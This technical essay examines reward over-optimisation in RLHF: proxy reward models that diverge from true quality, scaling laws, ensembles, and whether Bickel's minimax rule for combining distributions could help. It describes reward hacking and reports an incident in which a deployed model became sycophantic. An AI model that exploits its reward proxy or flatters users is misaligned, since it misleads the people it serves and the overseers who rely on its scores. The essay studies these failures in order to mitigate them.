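# Combining conflicting reward models by a minimax rule: does it limit reward over-optimisation?

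## Reward models, over-optimisation and ensembles

A reward model is a learned function that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, higher for better responses. Developers train one because they cannot ask a person to judge every response a language model produces during training. They collect a limited set of human judgements, fit the reward model to them, and adjust the language model so that its responses score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

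The learned score (the proxy reward) only approximates the quality developers care about (the true reward). If they optimise a language model against the proxy for long enough, it tends to drift towards responses that the reward model overrates. Past some point the true reward falls while the proxy keeps rising, which researchers call reward over-optimisation. A common remedy is to train several reward models (an ensemble) and combine their scores, but developers still have to decide how to combine scores that conflict. Statisticians have a similar problem with conflicting probability distributions, and in 2011 David Bickel proposed a rule that uses a game to set each distribution's weight. Whether such a rule could limit over-optimisation depends on how reward models learn and how they go wrong.

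### Learning scores from comparisons

Most reward models learn from pairs. An annotator sees a prompt x and two responses, A and B, and picks the better one. To turn such picks into scores, developers assume a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r is the reward model and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a probability. Equal scores give a 50% chance that the annotator prefers A. The chance rises to 73% if A leads by one point and 95% if it leads by three. Training adjusts r to make the recorded picks as probable as possible.

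In practice the reward model is usually a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. For example, *OR Else* (2026), a work on policy optimisation, uses a frozen Llama model with a small trainable head of about a million parameters, trained on 8,000 pairs of responses. The training loss for a pair is 0.693 (the logarithm of 2) when both responses score the same, and it shrinks towards zero as the preferred response's score rises above the other's. The trained model ranked only 60–61% of its own training pairs correctly. That is a weak result, but disagreement between human annotators limits what any reward model can achieve. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) puts typical agreement between annotators at 60–75%.

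The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 5 to the score of every response to one prompt leaves all the predicted preferences unchanged. Comparisons therefore fix the scores only up to a constant for each prompt. This is harmless with a single reward model, but it matters with two.

### Two ways of optimising a score

Optimisation starts from a reference policy, the language model as it was before anyone optimised it. ("Policy" is the usual word for a language model seen as a set of probabilities over responses.) To measure how far the optimised policy has moved, researchers use the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence. For two distributions P and Q it is the average, under P, of the log-ratio of P to Q:

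D(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log [P(y) / Q(y)]

Suppose the reference policy Q gives a short answer half the time and a long answer half the time, while the optimised policy P gives the long answer 90% of the time. Then D(P‖Q) = 0.9 log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.5), which is about 0.37 nats (the unit when using natural logarithms). Swapping the two distributions gives 0.51, so the order matters. The divergence is zero only when P and Q are identical, and it is infinite when P produces something that Q never does.

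Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty looks for the policy π that makes

E[r(x, y)] − β D(π‖π₀)

as large as possible, where π₀ is the reference policy, the expectation runs over responses y drawn from π, and β sets the price of moving away. This problem has an exact solution. Take the probability that the reference policy gives to each response, multiply it by exp(r/β), and rescale so that the results sum to one:

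π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z

Substituting π* into the objective gives β log Z − β D(π‖π*). A KL divergence is never negative, so the best choice is π = π*. Adding a constant to every score for a prompt multiplies the numerator and Z by the same factor, which leaves π* unchanged. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) therefore treats reward functions that differ only by such a constant as one class. Real training runs only approximate π*, usually with an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which improves the policy in many small steps.

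Best-of-n needs no training of the policy at all. The reference policy writes n responses, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is at most

log n − (n − 1)/n

The formula comes from ranking responses by score. If no two responses tie, the winner's percentile u (from 0 to 1) has density n·u^(n−1), and the KL divergence of that density from a uniform one equals the formula exactly. When the reference policy often repeats responses, the true divergence is smaller. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) therefore treats the formula as an upper bound, whereas earlier work had used it as an equality. The divergence is at most 1.8 nats with 16 samples and 5.9 with 1,000, so best-of-n moves away from the reference policy slowly, and each further step takes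 more computation.

### Over-optimisation

A toy case from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) is enough to produce the problem. A reference policy gives two ordinary responses 49% of the time each, and a third, odd one 2% of the time. Their true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward model is partly sensitive to a spurious feature that the odd response has in abundance, so its scores are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. On typical output this reward model looks informative, since it ranks the two common responses correctly. Putting the numbers into the formula for π* gives:

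| β | KL from reference (nats) | Average proxy reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| no optimisation | 0 | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.617 | 0.861 |
| 0.005 | 2.30 | 0.634 | 0.555 |
| approaching 0 | 3.91 | 0.640 | 0.400 |

Light optimisation moves probability from the second response to the first, which raises true quality. Heavy optimisation moves it to the third, and true quality falls well below its starting level. The proxy reward rises at every step, so it is impossible to tell from that reward alone when to stop.

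Researchers had noticed this pattern in real language models before 2022 but had seldom measured it, because tracking the true reward means paying people to judge responses at every stage. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this expense by replacing the people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose scores they treated as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on those labels. Finally, they optimised a language model against each proxy and recorded how the gold score changed.

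Gold reward rose and then fell, and two fitted parameters, a and b, were enough to describe each curve. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold reward was close to d(a − b·d) for best-of-n and d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning, with a and b fitted separately for each method. The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at d = a/2b and returns to zero at d = a/b. Gao and colleagues settled on this form using data up to n = 1,000, and it then successfully predicted the results of their later run at n = 60,000. Gold reward declined more slowly with larger proxies, which had smaller values of b. Training the proxies on more comparisons also helped, though with fewer than about 2,000 they were barely better than chance.

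In these runs, the KL penalty stopped the policy earlier on the same curve without improving the curve. Gao and colleagues warned, however, that this result might be sensitive to the training settings.

Random noise in the proxy does not explain why the gold score falls instead of levelling off. If the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, selecting for a high proxy score partly selects for noise, so the true reward rises more slowly than the proxy but does not fall. With equal variances, each extra point of proxy reward brings half a point of true reward on average. A decline requires errors that get worse in the places where optimisation takes the policy. Their example is answer length: if longer answers are better throughout the training data, the reward model may learn that longer is always better, and optimisation will then push the policy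 to lengths where this is no longer true. They expected such errors to account for most of the decline, which is a plausible reading of the curves, but they did not test it directly.

One limit of the set-up is that the gold model is a neural network of the same family as the proxies, so its mistakes may resemble theirs in a way that human mistakes would not. The set-up also leaves out any gap between what annotators choose and what they want.

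A recent rerun on newer models suggests that collecting more data reduces over-optimisation only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. The best gold reward they could reach grew roughly in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. When M rises 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, √(log M) grows by only about 40%. For the smallest proxies, a plain logarithm fitted almost equally well, so it is less certain exactly how the reward grows with M than that it grows slowly.

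Over-optimisation also occurs with newer kinds of reward than the reward models on which Gao and colleagues first measured it. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions, using a cheap language model to judge each answer against a list of criteria. This reward is still a proxy, although it does not come from pairwise comparisons. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge graded the same answers. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by more than 21 points from its peak. The stronger judge is also imperfect, but a constant bias would shift all its scores by the same amount and so could not cause the decline.

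A better scorer can postpone the decline, perhaps for a long time. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) reports similar training with a weak judge and with a strong one. Under the weak judge, performance on an outside medical benchmark peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. Under the strong judge, it was still improving when training ended. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that some flaws in a proxy do no damage. For example, a reward model that overrates every response by the same amount still ranks them perfectly. The harm comes from errors that favour some responses over others.

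### Why reward models disagree

Such errors differ a good deal between reward models; if they didn't, adding a second model would not help. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings and found that they gave widely different scores to a single correct answer about who created Superman. Some of that spread may be only the free constant for each prompt, but not all disagreement is harmless. Preference data are scarce compared with the text used to train language models, and they leave many scores undetermined. Those scores then depend on chance, through the random starting values of the scoring layer and the order of the training examples.

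Differences between reward models hardly show on data similar to their training data. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) built 25 reward models for each of three tasks at each of three sizes, varying only the random seeds for pretraining and fine-tuning. On held-out data similar to the training data, the models' accuracy varied by about one percentage point or less. Yet when two models with different pretraining seeds each chose the best of 16 responses on a summarisation or dialogue task, they made different choices more than half the time. Agreement on how to rank responses dropped further as reinforcement learning moved the policy away from its starting point. The models therefore disagree in the region where over-optimisation happens, and this disagreement may be a warning sign.

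Combining them is therefore a natural idea, because when one model overrates a strange response by accident, the others probably do not, and their scores can lower the combined score. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) shows that errors in the reward enter the optimised policy π* exponentially. If the proxy overrates a response by half a point, the response's probability is multiplied by 1.6 when β is 1 and by 148 when β is 0.1, before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. The paper also proves that if reward models are right on average, optimising the mean of k of them approaches the result of optimising the true reward, with a gap that shrinks like 1/√k. This is a strong condition, since it excludes shared errors, which all the models make on the same response and averaging does not reduce. In experiments, ensembles have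 reduced over-optimisation but have not always removed it.

A single ensemble member that greatly overrates a response can inflate the mean score, so Coste and colleagues also tried scoring each response by the lowest score that any member gives it. This protects the policy as long as at least one member does not overrate the response, but it may penalise good responses that one member underrates.

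The mean and the minimum can favour different responses. Suppose one reward model gives responses A and B the scores 3 and 1, and another gives them −1 and 0.5. The mean favours A and the minimum favours B. Now add 3 to both of the second model's scores, which changes none of its predicted preferences. The mean still favours A, but now the minimum does too. The models' scores must therefore be made comparable before taking the minimum. Eisenstein and colleagues did this by adding a training term that pushes the sum of the two responses' scores in each preference pair towards zero.

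The weights given to reward signals also matter in deployed models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and among other changes added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when tested individually, but the updated model was markedly sycophantic, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. The company's early assessment, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

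OpenAI could at least say afterwards which signal had deserved more weight. With an ensemble of equally accurate reward models, we usually don't know which model deserves more weight. Taking the mean relies on the models' errors cancelling out, and taking the minimum relies on at least one model being reliable on whatever outputs the policy produces. Nobody can confirm either condition from the scores alone, so it is unclear how to combine the models.

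## The game-theoretic rule for combining conflicting distributions

Bickel designed the rule for cases in which several statistical methods suit a data set equally well but give conflicting answers. Averaging the answers requires weights, and earlier rules mostly took these from somebody's judgement of how credible each source was. Bickel's rule instead uses a game to derive the weights from the distributions themselves. A 2011 preprint, *Resolving conflicts between statistical methods by probability combination*, and a 2012 journal version, *Game-theoretic probability combination with applications to resolving conflicts between statistical methods*, describe the game.

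### Three players and two sets

The game uses two sets of distributions. The plausible set contains every distribution that could be the true one, given outside knowledge. The combining set contains the distributions that the available methods have produced. Suppose four methods estimate the probability of some hypothesis at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.97, and outside knowledge puts it between 0.05 and 0.95. All four distributions are in the combining set, but only those with probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 are also in the plausible set.

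There are three players:

- Nature picks the true distribution P from the plausible set.
- Chooser, a statistician who refuses to combine methods, picks one distribution R from the combining set.
- Combiner, a statistician who is willing to combine them, may pick any distribution Q.

Each statistician's first aim is to be close to the truth, which means a small D(P‖Q) for Combiner and a small D(P‖R) for Chooser. Between two equally close moves, each prefers the one that gives the bigger lead over the other statistician. Chooser's lead is D(P‖Q) − D(P‖R), and Combiner's lead is the negative of that. This ranking is lexicographic because the second aim matters only when moves tie on the first.

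Nature receives the same payoff as Chooser, so the two act as a team, and this makes the game easy to solve. The team first wants D(P‖R) to be small. If the two sets overlap, it can reach zero by having Nature and Chooser pick the same distribution. Every distribution in the overlap achieves this, so the tie-breaking aim decides between them. Chooser's lead is now just D(P‖Q), and the team therefore picks whichever member of the overlap is farthest from Q. Combiner, expecting this, picks the Q whose farthest member is as near as possible:

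Q* = the distribution Q that minimises max D(P‖Q), with the maximum over all P in the overlap

This distribution is the centroid of the overlap. Bickel states in Theorem 1 that it solves the game whenever the overlap is not empty. In the example the centroid is 0.285. If Combiner picked 0.3, the team would choose 0.1, which is 0.116 nats away, because 0.5 is only 0.087 nats away. At 0.285, both distances are 0.102 nats.

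The rule also covers cases with little or no overlap. Bickel considers two p-values from different tests of the same hypothesis, with a lower limit on the plausible probabilities. If only one p-value is above the limit, the rule returns that p-value. If both are below it, the rule returns the limit, because Nature picks the plausible value nearest to a reported one and Combiner matches it.

Small changes to the plausible set can therefore have large effects. In the example, the answer stays at 0.285 with a lower limit of 0.09 but rises to 0.399 with a limit of 0.11, which excludes the method that gave 0.1.

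Because Nature helps Chooser, it picks only distributions that some method has produced. Without that alliance, Nature could pick the worst distribution in the whole plausible range from 0.05 to 0.95, and Combiner's best answer would be 0.5 whatever the methods had found. This restriction is why Bickel describes the rule as less cautious than an ordinary minimax strategy, but Bickel gives no independent reason for Nature to help Chooser. I would read the game as a way of stating the assumption that one of the plausible methods is exactly right and nobody knows which.

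The safest answer also depends on the choice of loss. Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, study a game in which the loss is −log Q(x) for the outcome x that occurs. If the true probability may lie anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5, the safest answer in their game is 0.5, the value with the highest entropy. Using the KL divergence instead subtracts the loss that even someone who knew the true distribution would incur, which lowers the answer to 0.285. Grünwald and Dawid do not argue for minimax methods, and they warn that these methods have problems of their own.

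### Finding the centroid

The method that gave 0.3 had no influence on the answer. Bickel's Theorem 2 generalises this: with finitely many distributions in the overlap, only the extreme ones matter, meaning those that are not weighted averages of the others. The reason is that KL divergence is convex in its first argument, as Polyanskiy and Wu (2023), in *Information Theory*, prove. If P is an average of P₁, …, Pₖ with weights a₁, …, aₖ, then

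D(P‖Q) ≤ a₁D(P₁‖Q) + … + aₖD(Pₖ‖Q)

An average cannot exceed its largest term, so at least one Pᵢ is at least as far from Q as P is. Leaving P out therefore does not change the largest distance for any Q, so it cannot change the centroid.

The rule therefore ignores how many methods agree. Adding twenty more methods that give 0.3 would leave the answer at 0.285, and so would adding twenty copies of the method that gave 0.1. This is useful if the methods are near-copies of each other, since a plain average would count the same estimate many times. But if they are independent and mostly right, the rule discards the evidence in their agreement.

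To compute the centroid, Bickel borrows a result from the theory of communication. Imagine a noisy channel in which a sender transmits one of k symbols, and the receiver sees an output with distribution Pᵢ when the symbol is i. If the sender uses symbol i with probability wᵢ, the outputs overall follow the mixture P_w = Σ wᵢPᵢ. The average information that one output carries about the symbol is

I(w) = Σ wᵢ D(Pᵢ‖P_w)

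The largest value of I(w) over all weights is the channel's capacity, C. According to the redundancy-capacity theorem, C is also the distance from the centroid to the farthest member of the set, and mixing the members with the weights that achieve capacity gives the centroid. "Redundancy" is the extra message length that results from using a code designed for Q when the true distribution is P, and it averages D(P‖Q) per outcome. In a short summary of the work, *Information-theoretic probability combination with applications to reconciling statistical methods*, Bickel traces the theorem to a 1974 presentation by Robert Gallager and to publications by Ryabko in 1979 and by Davisson and Leon-Garcia in 1980.

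The proof takes two steps. For any weights w and any Q,

Σ wᵢ D(Pᵢ‖Q) = I(w) + D(P_w‖Q)

The left side is an average of distances from Q, so the largest distance is at least I(w). No Q can therefore bring the largest distance below C. The mixture with the capacity-achieving weights reaches C, because at those weights every distribution with a positive weight is exactly C away from the mixture, and every distribution with zero weight is at most C away. *Analysis of the Convergence Speed of the Arimoto-Blahut Algorithm* (Nakagawa, Takei and colleagues, 2020) uses this condition as its starting point.

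The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm finds these weights by repeating one update. It starts from equal weights, measures how far each distribution is from the current mixture, and multiplies each weight by the exponential of that distance before rescaling:

new wᵢ ∝ wᵢ exp D(Pᵢ‖P_w)

Distributions far from the mixture gain weight, which pulls the mixture towards them. With 0.1 and 0.5, the first mixture is 0.3, the distances are 0.116 and 0.087, and the weight on 0.1 rises from 0.5 to 0.507. Further updates raise it to 0.538. Polyanskiy and Wu also give a stopping test, which uses the fact that C always lies between the weighted average of the current distances and the largest of them. For the first mixture, these bounds are 0.102 and 0.116 nats.

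The algorithm usually converges exponentially fast. But Nakagawa and colleagues show that the error may shrink only in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of updates, when some distribution lies exactly C from the centroid but has zero weight.

### Two outcomes

With only two possible outcomes, each distribution is a single probability, and the extreme ones are the lowest and the highest, p and q. Both must have positive weight. (If one had none, the centroid would coincide with the other, at distance zero, and the first would be farther away than the condition allows.) The combined probability m is therefore equally far from both. Write H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) for the entropy in nats. Then

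D(p‖m) = −H(p) − p log m − (1 − p) log(1 − m)

Setting this equal to the same expression for q and collecting terms gives

logit(m) = −(H(q) − H(p)) / (q − p), where logit(m) = log[m / (1 − m)]

For probabilities of 0.1 and 0.5, the entropies are 0.325 and 0.693, so logit(m) = −0.368/0.4 = −0.92 and m = 0.285. For 0 and 0.5, the logit is −0.693/0.5, which is −log 4, so m = 0.2 exactly. The table compares the rule with two simpler ones, a plain average and an equally weighted logarithmic pool (a geometric average rescaled to sum to one).

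| Lowest and highest | Bickel's rule | Weights | Plain average | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.5 | 0.285 | 0.54 and 0.46 | 0.300 | 0.250 |
| 0 and 0.5 | 0.200 | 0.60 and 0.40 | 0.250 | 0 |
| 0.001 and 0.2 | 0.078 | 0.61 and 0.39 | 0.101 | 0.016 |
| 0 and 0.01 | 0.0037 | 0.63 and 0.37 | 0.005 | 0 |

In each row, the probability nearer zero gets the larger weight. The KL divergence rises steeply when Q gives a likely outcome too little probability, but it also depends on proportional differences. Near zero, a given change in m changes the odds by a large proportion, so the divergences balance below the midpoint. As a check, the formula for such channels in *The Log-Volume of Optimal Codes for Memoryless Channels* (2013) also gives weights of 0.6 and 0.4 for 0 and 0.5.

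The weights in the last row are close to a general limit. No weight can exceed 1 − 1/e, about 63%, so with two distributions the other gets at least 37%. Bickel credits this bound to *The uniform distribution as a universal prior* (Shulman and Feder, 2004). Majani and Rumsey had conjectured it, and *On a conjecture of Majani and Rumsey* (Liang, 2004) proved it for any finite number of distributions.

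A later proof by Kumar and Manolakos (2012), in *No input symbol should occur more frequently than 1-1/e*, shows where the 1/e comes from. They prove that when one of two different distributions has a weight of 1/e, it is always farther from the mixture than the other is. Moving weight towards the farther distribution raises I(w), so its best weight must be more than 1/e. The same holds for the other distribution, so both best weights lie strictly between 1/e and 1 − 1/e.

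With more than two distributions, Kumar and Manolakos treat all but one as a bundle with fixed internal proportions. The information then has two parts. The first is about whether the output came from the single distribution or the bundle, and by the two-distribution result it peaks before the single distribution's weight reaches 1 − 1/e. The second is about which member of the bundle produced the output, and it only falls as the bundle loses weight. The total must therefore also peak before the single distribution's weight reaches 1 − 1/e.

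The weights are so close to equal that computing them may not be worth the trouble. Shulman and Feder found that equal weights on two distributions lose at most 0.011 bit of information, or 6% of capacity. But that loss is in the weighted average of the distances, while the rule is meant to control the largest distance. For 0 and 0.5, equal weights reduce the average by only 3% but raise the largest distance from 0.223 to 0.288 nats, or by 29%. Even so, the combined probability moves only from 0.2 to 0.25. With many methods, dropping the ones in the middle can change the result more. If five methods report 0.1, 0.1, 0.12, 0.15 and 0.5, their plain average is 0.194, well below the 0.285 that Bickel's rule gives.

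### Three or more distributions

Bickel's abstract describes the weights as close enough to each other that no extreme distribution dominates. With three or more distributions, the upper limit of 63% still holds but the lower limit disappears. An extreme distribution can have no weight at all. Take these three over the outcomes a, b and c:

- P₁ = (0.9, 0.05, 0.05)
- P₂ = (0.05, 0.9, 0.05)
- P₃ = (0.45, 0.45, 0.10)

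P₃ is extreme, because every mixture of P₁ and P₂ gives c a probability of 0.05. The even mixture of P₁ and P₂, (0.475, 0.475, 0.05), is 0.463 nats from each of them and only 0.021 nats from P₃. These distances satisfy the condition for the best weights, so the weights are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and P₃ has no influence.

The example shows a gap in the preprint's proof of Theorem 2. The proof treats all extreme distributions as equally far from the centroid, on the grounds that unequal distances would contradict the definitions. In the example, the distances are 0.463, 0.463 and 0.021, which contradicts none of the definitions. The theorem still holds, because the convexity argument above proves it without relying on equal distances.

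A lemma that the proof relies on also needs correcting. As worded, it identifies any distribution equally far from all the extreme ones as the centroid. In the example, a distribution that gives a and b just under 0.5 each and c about 0.0000076 is 0.853 nats from all three extreme distributions, so its largest distance is nearly twice that of the true centroid. The lemma holds if the equidistant distribution is also a weighted average of the extreme ones, which this one is not.

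Nakagawa and colleagues explain such cases by comparing them to triangles. The smallest circle around an acute triangle passes through all three corners. The smallest circle around an obtuse triangle has the longest side as its diameter, and the third corner lies inside the circle. The point equally far from all three corners is then outside the triangle. In their numerical examples, two distributions stay fixed at (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) while the third varies. At (0.25, 0.25, 0.5), the third has a weight of 0.138. At (0.35, 0.35, 0.3), it has zero weight, although it is still extreme.

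Whether this is a fault depends on what the rule is for. Combiner already does better against P₃ than against the other two, so a player concerned only with the worst case has no reason to move towards P₃. But the rule will not suit somebody who wants every dissenting method to influence the result.

### The gene-expression case

Bickel applied the rule to measurements of gene activity in ripening tomatoes. Of the 13,440 genes in the data, 6,103 had complete measurements in all six replicates. For each of these, three methods estimated the probability that a mutation had not changed the gene's activity, called the local false discovery rate. One assumed a standard distribution for the p-values of unaffected genes, another estimated that distribution from the data, and the third used q-values, a measure designed for a slightly different purpose.

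Bickel set a lower limit on the plausible probability for each gene, using the data and an assumption about how many genes the mutation leaves unaffected. Some q-values fell below this limit, so the rule excluded the q-value method for every gene, including those where its answers were plausible. The rule gave the remaining two methods weights of 0.43 (standard distribution) and 0.57 (estimated distribution) for all 6,103 genes.

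These weights solve a slightly different game from the one in Theorem 1. Bickel's formula adds the KL divergences gene by gene, which requires the combined distribution to treat genes as independent, but a mixture of two methods does not do that even if each method does. Suppose one method gives every gene a 0.1 probability of being unaffected and the other gives every gene 0.5. Learning that one gene is unaffected then makes the second method more credible, which raises the probability that each of the other genes is unaffected. The formula is correct if Combiner may only choose distributions with independent genes. Without that restriction, each weight would approach one half if the two methods' joint distributions over thousands of genes barely overlapped.

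Nobody knew which genes the mutation had affected, so the case illustrates how to apply the rule but cannot test its accuracy. The preprint also contains no simulation in which the true answer is known.

### Linear or logarithmic pooling

Bickel's rule produces a linear pool, a weighted arithmetic average of distributions. The main alternative is the logarithmic pool, and statisticians have argued for decades about which is better. Machine learning researchers use both, and usually call them mixtures and products of experts. According to *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), linear pooling is far more common among forecasters.

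Bickel's main argument for linear pooling is the marginalisation property. The combined probability of an event should be the same whether we combine the full distributions or just each method's probability for that event. Linear pools with fixed weights have this property, but logarithmic pools do not. P₁ and P₂ above both give outcome c a probability of 5%, but their equally weighted logarithmic pool gives it 10.5%. Bickel expects a combination to perform poorly as an estimator if it can depart from a unanimous estimate in this way.

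That argument supports linear pools in general better than it supports Bickel's rule, whose weights are not fixed. The rule gives outcome c a probability of 0.05 when applied to P₁, P₂ and P₃, but 0.074 when applied only to their probabilities for c, which are 0.05, 0.05 and 0.10. It therefore lacks the full marginalisation property, although it respects unanimity, since any weighted average of equal numbers is the same number.

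Logarithmic pools have a different advantage, called external Bayesianity. When new evidence arrives, updating each distribution and then pooling gives the same result as pooling first and then updating. Suppose two experts give a hypothesis probabilities of 0.1 and 0.5, then see evidence nine times as likely if the hypothesis is true. Their probabilities rise to 0.5 and 0.9. An equally weighted logarithmic pool gives 0.75 in either order, while Bickel's rule gives 0.715 if the experts update first and 0.782 if they pool first. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) cites a result that no formula has both this property and the marginalisation property, except the trivial one that copies a single expert. It also reports an objection to the whole debate, from Lindley and from Genest and Zidek, that a pooled distribution is nobody's belief and so need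 not behave like one.

Bickel accepts that external Bayesianity matters more to an agent who hears independent reports from other Bayesian agents. The rule is for methods applied to the same data, whose results are highly dependent and may not represent anyone's beliefs. But dependence alone does not determine which pooling rule is right. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) shows that an equally weighted logarithmic pool is exactly right when two reports repeat the same evidence. If the reports are identical, a linear pool is also right, so this case favours neither.

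The two pools also treat zeros differently. If one expert gives an outcome zero probability, a logarithmic pool does too, however likely the other experts consider it. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) counts the lack of this veto in linear pools as a disadvantage. For estimation, the lack of a veto can help, because one method that wrongly rules out an outcome doesn't force the pooled probability to zero.

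Much of the disagreement results from using different directions of the KL divergence. *Hellinger Multimodal Variational Autoencoders* (2026) notes that minimising a weighted sum of divergences gives a linear pool in one direction and a logarithmic pool in the other. Bickel measures D(P‖Q), with the true distribution first, and so obtains a linear pool. Reversing the divergence in the centroid problem would give a logarithmic pool and change the answer for 0.1 and 0.5 from 0.285 to 0.268.

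A worst-case argument can also lead to logarithmic pooling without reversing anything. In *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021), Neyman and Roughgarden look for the combined forecast with the largest guaranteed improvement over trusting one expert chosen at random, with the probabilities of choosing each expert fixed in advance. If the score is the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, the best forecast is the logarithmic pool. For experts at 0.1 and 0.5 with equal weights, the pool is 0.25, which beats the random choice by 0.112 nats whether or not the event occurs. Bickel's 0.285 guarantees an improvement of only 0.064 nats. In Bickel's game, however, 0.285 does better because it is at most 0.102 nats from the truth, while 0.25 can be as far as 0.144 nats away.

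The two games give Nature different choices. Neyman and Roughgarden's guarantee covers every outcome and assumes nothing about which expert is right, but someone has to supply the weights. Bickel's rule determines the weights, but its guarantee holds only if the true distribution is one of the plausible distributions the methods produced, or an average of them.

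## What the rule becomes when applied to reward models

Bickel's rule combines probability distributions, but a reward model outputs a score, so developers must first decide which distribution each reward model in an ensemble represents. It could be the model's predicted preferences between pairs of responses, a belief about the true reward, or the policy that results from optimising the model's score. Each choice leads to a different method. Where the resulting method limits the damage from an exploited reward model, a plain average of the same distributions would usually limit it about as much. The calculations below assume that the plausible set includes every reward model in the ensemble.

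### Combining predicted preferences

The Bradley–Terry formula already turns the difference between two scores into a probability, so this translation needs no new assumptions. The free constants in the scores cancel out in the subtraction, so they don't cause a problem.

Suppose three reward models put the probability that an annotator prefers response A to response B at 0.95, 0.60 and 0.10. There are only two outcomes, so the rule ignores the middle model. The entropies of 0.10 and 0.95 are 0.325 and 0.199, which gives

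logit(m) = (0.325 − 0.199) / 0.85 = 0.149

and m is about 0.54. In terms of scores, A leads by 0.15 points, while the mean of the three models' leads is 0.38. The rule has turned a sharp conflict into a near-tie, and a policy trained on it has little reason to move towards either response.

However, the more confident of the two extreme models determines which response wins, whether or not it is the sceptical one. This is because the formula gives a probability above one half exactly when the higher extreme is farther from one half than the lower one. With only two reward models, the rule always favours the same response as the mean of their scores. For example, if one model gives A a lead of 3 and the other gives B a lead of 2, both methods favour A. In best-of-n with two models, the rule therefore selects the response with the highest mean score, just as averaging would.

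With more models, the rule can do worse than the mean. Suppose four models score B 2 points above A, and a fifth scores A 3 points above B. The mean favours B by one point, but the rule gives A a 55% chance. If the policy has learned to exploit the fifth model, the rule will choose A more often than not, though the mean would have rejected it.

Reinforcement learning also needs one number for each response, and the combined preferences may not provide one. If a score r exists, the log-odds around any cycle of responses must sum to zero, because

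(r(A) − r(B)) + (r(B) − r(C)) + (r(C) − r(A)) = 0

*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows the converse, so an exact Bradley–Terry score exists if and only if all these sums are zero. Mixtures of Bradley–Terry models usually don't meet this condition. Suppose one model scores A two points above B and B two points above C, while another scores all three equally. The rule then puts A 0.86 above B and B 0.86 above C, but A only 1.25 above C, whereas a single score would require 1.72.

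In that example the order is still consistent. With three models, even the order can break down:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Model 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Model 3 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

For A against B, the leads are 2, −3 and 1. B against C and C against A have the same three leads in a different order. Under the rule, B beats A, C beats B and A beats C, each with a probability of 55%. Averaging the probabilities produces a cycle in the opposite direction, and averaging the scores gives a three-way tie. According to *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025), a score can get the direction of every comparison right unless the preferences contain a cycle, and any longer cycle contains a cycle of three.

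Developers can still fit a score to cyclic preferences. In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) prove a lower limit on the extra training loss this causes when preferences are pooled from many annotators. The limit grows with the square of the cycle sums. In their example, three responses form a cycle in which each beats the next with a probability of 2/3. The best single score ties all three, which adds 0.057 nats of loss per comparison. In the example above, the extra loss is only about 0.005 nats, so the fit looks good even though the score preserves none of the order.

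If the disagreement is between people, keeping a mixture of reward models can be better than forcing a single score. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), mixtures of eight small reward models matched the shares of annotators' votes more closely than any single model that always picks one answer could. But that is a different aim from finding the true reward when some of the models are wrong.

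### Scoring against a reference response

One way to get a single number is to compare every response with the same reference response and use the combined probability as the reward. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) does this with a single reward model. The sigmoid keeps the reward between 0 and 1, so an extremely inflated score gives hardly more reward than a moderately high one.

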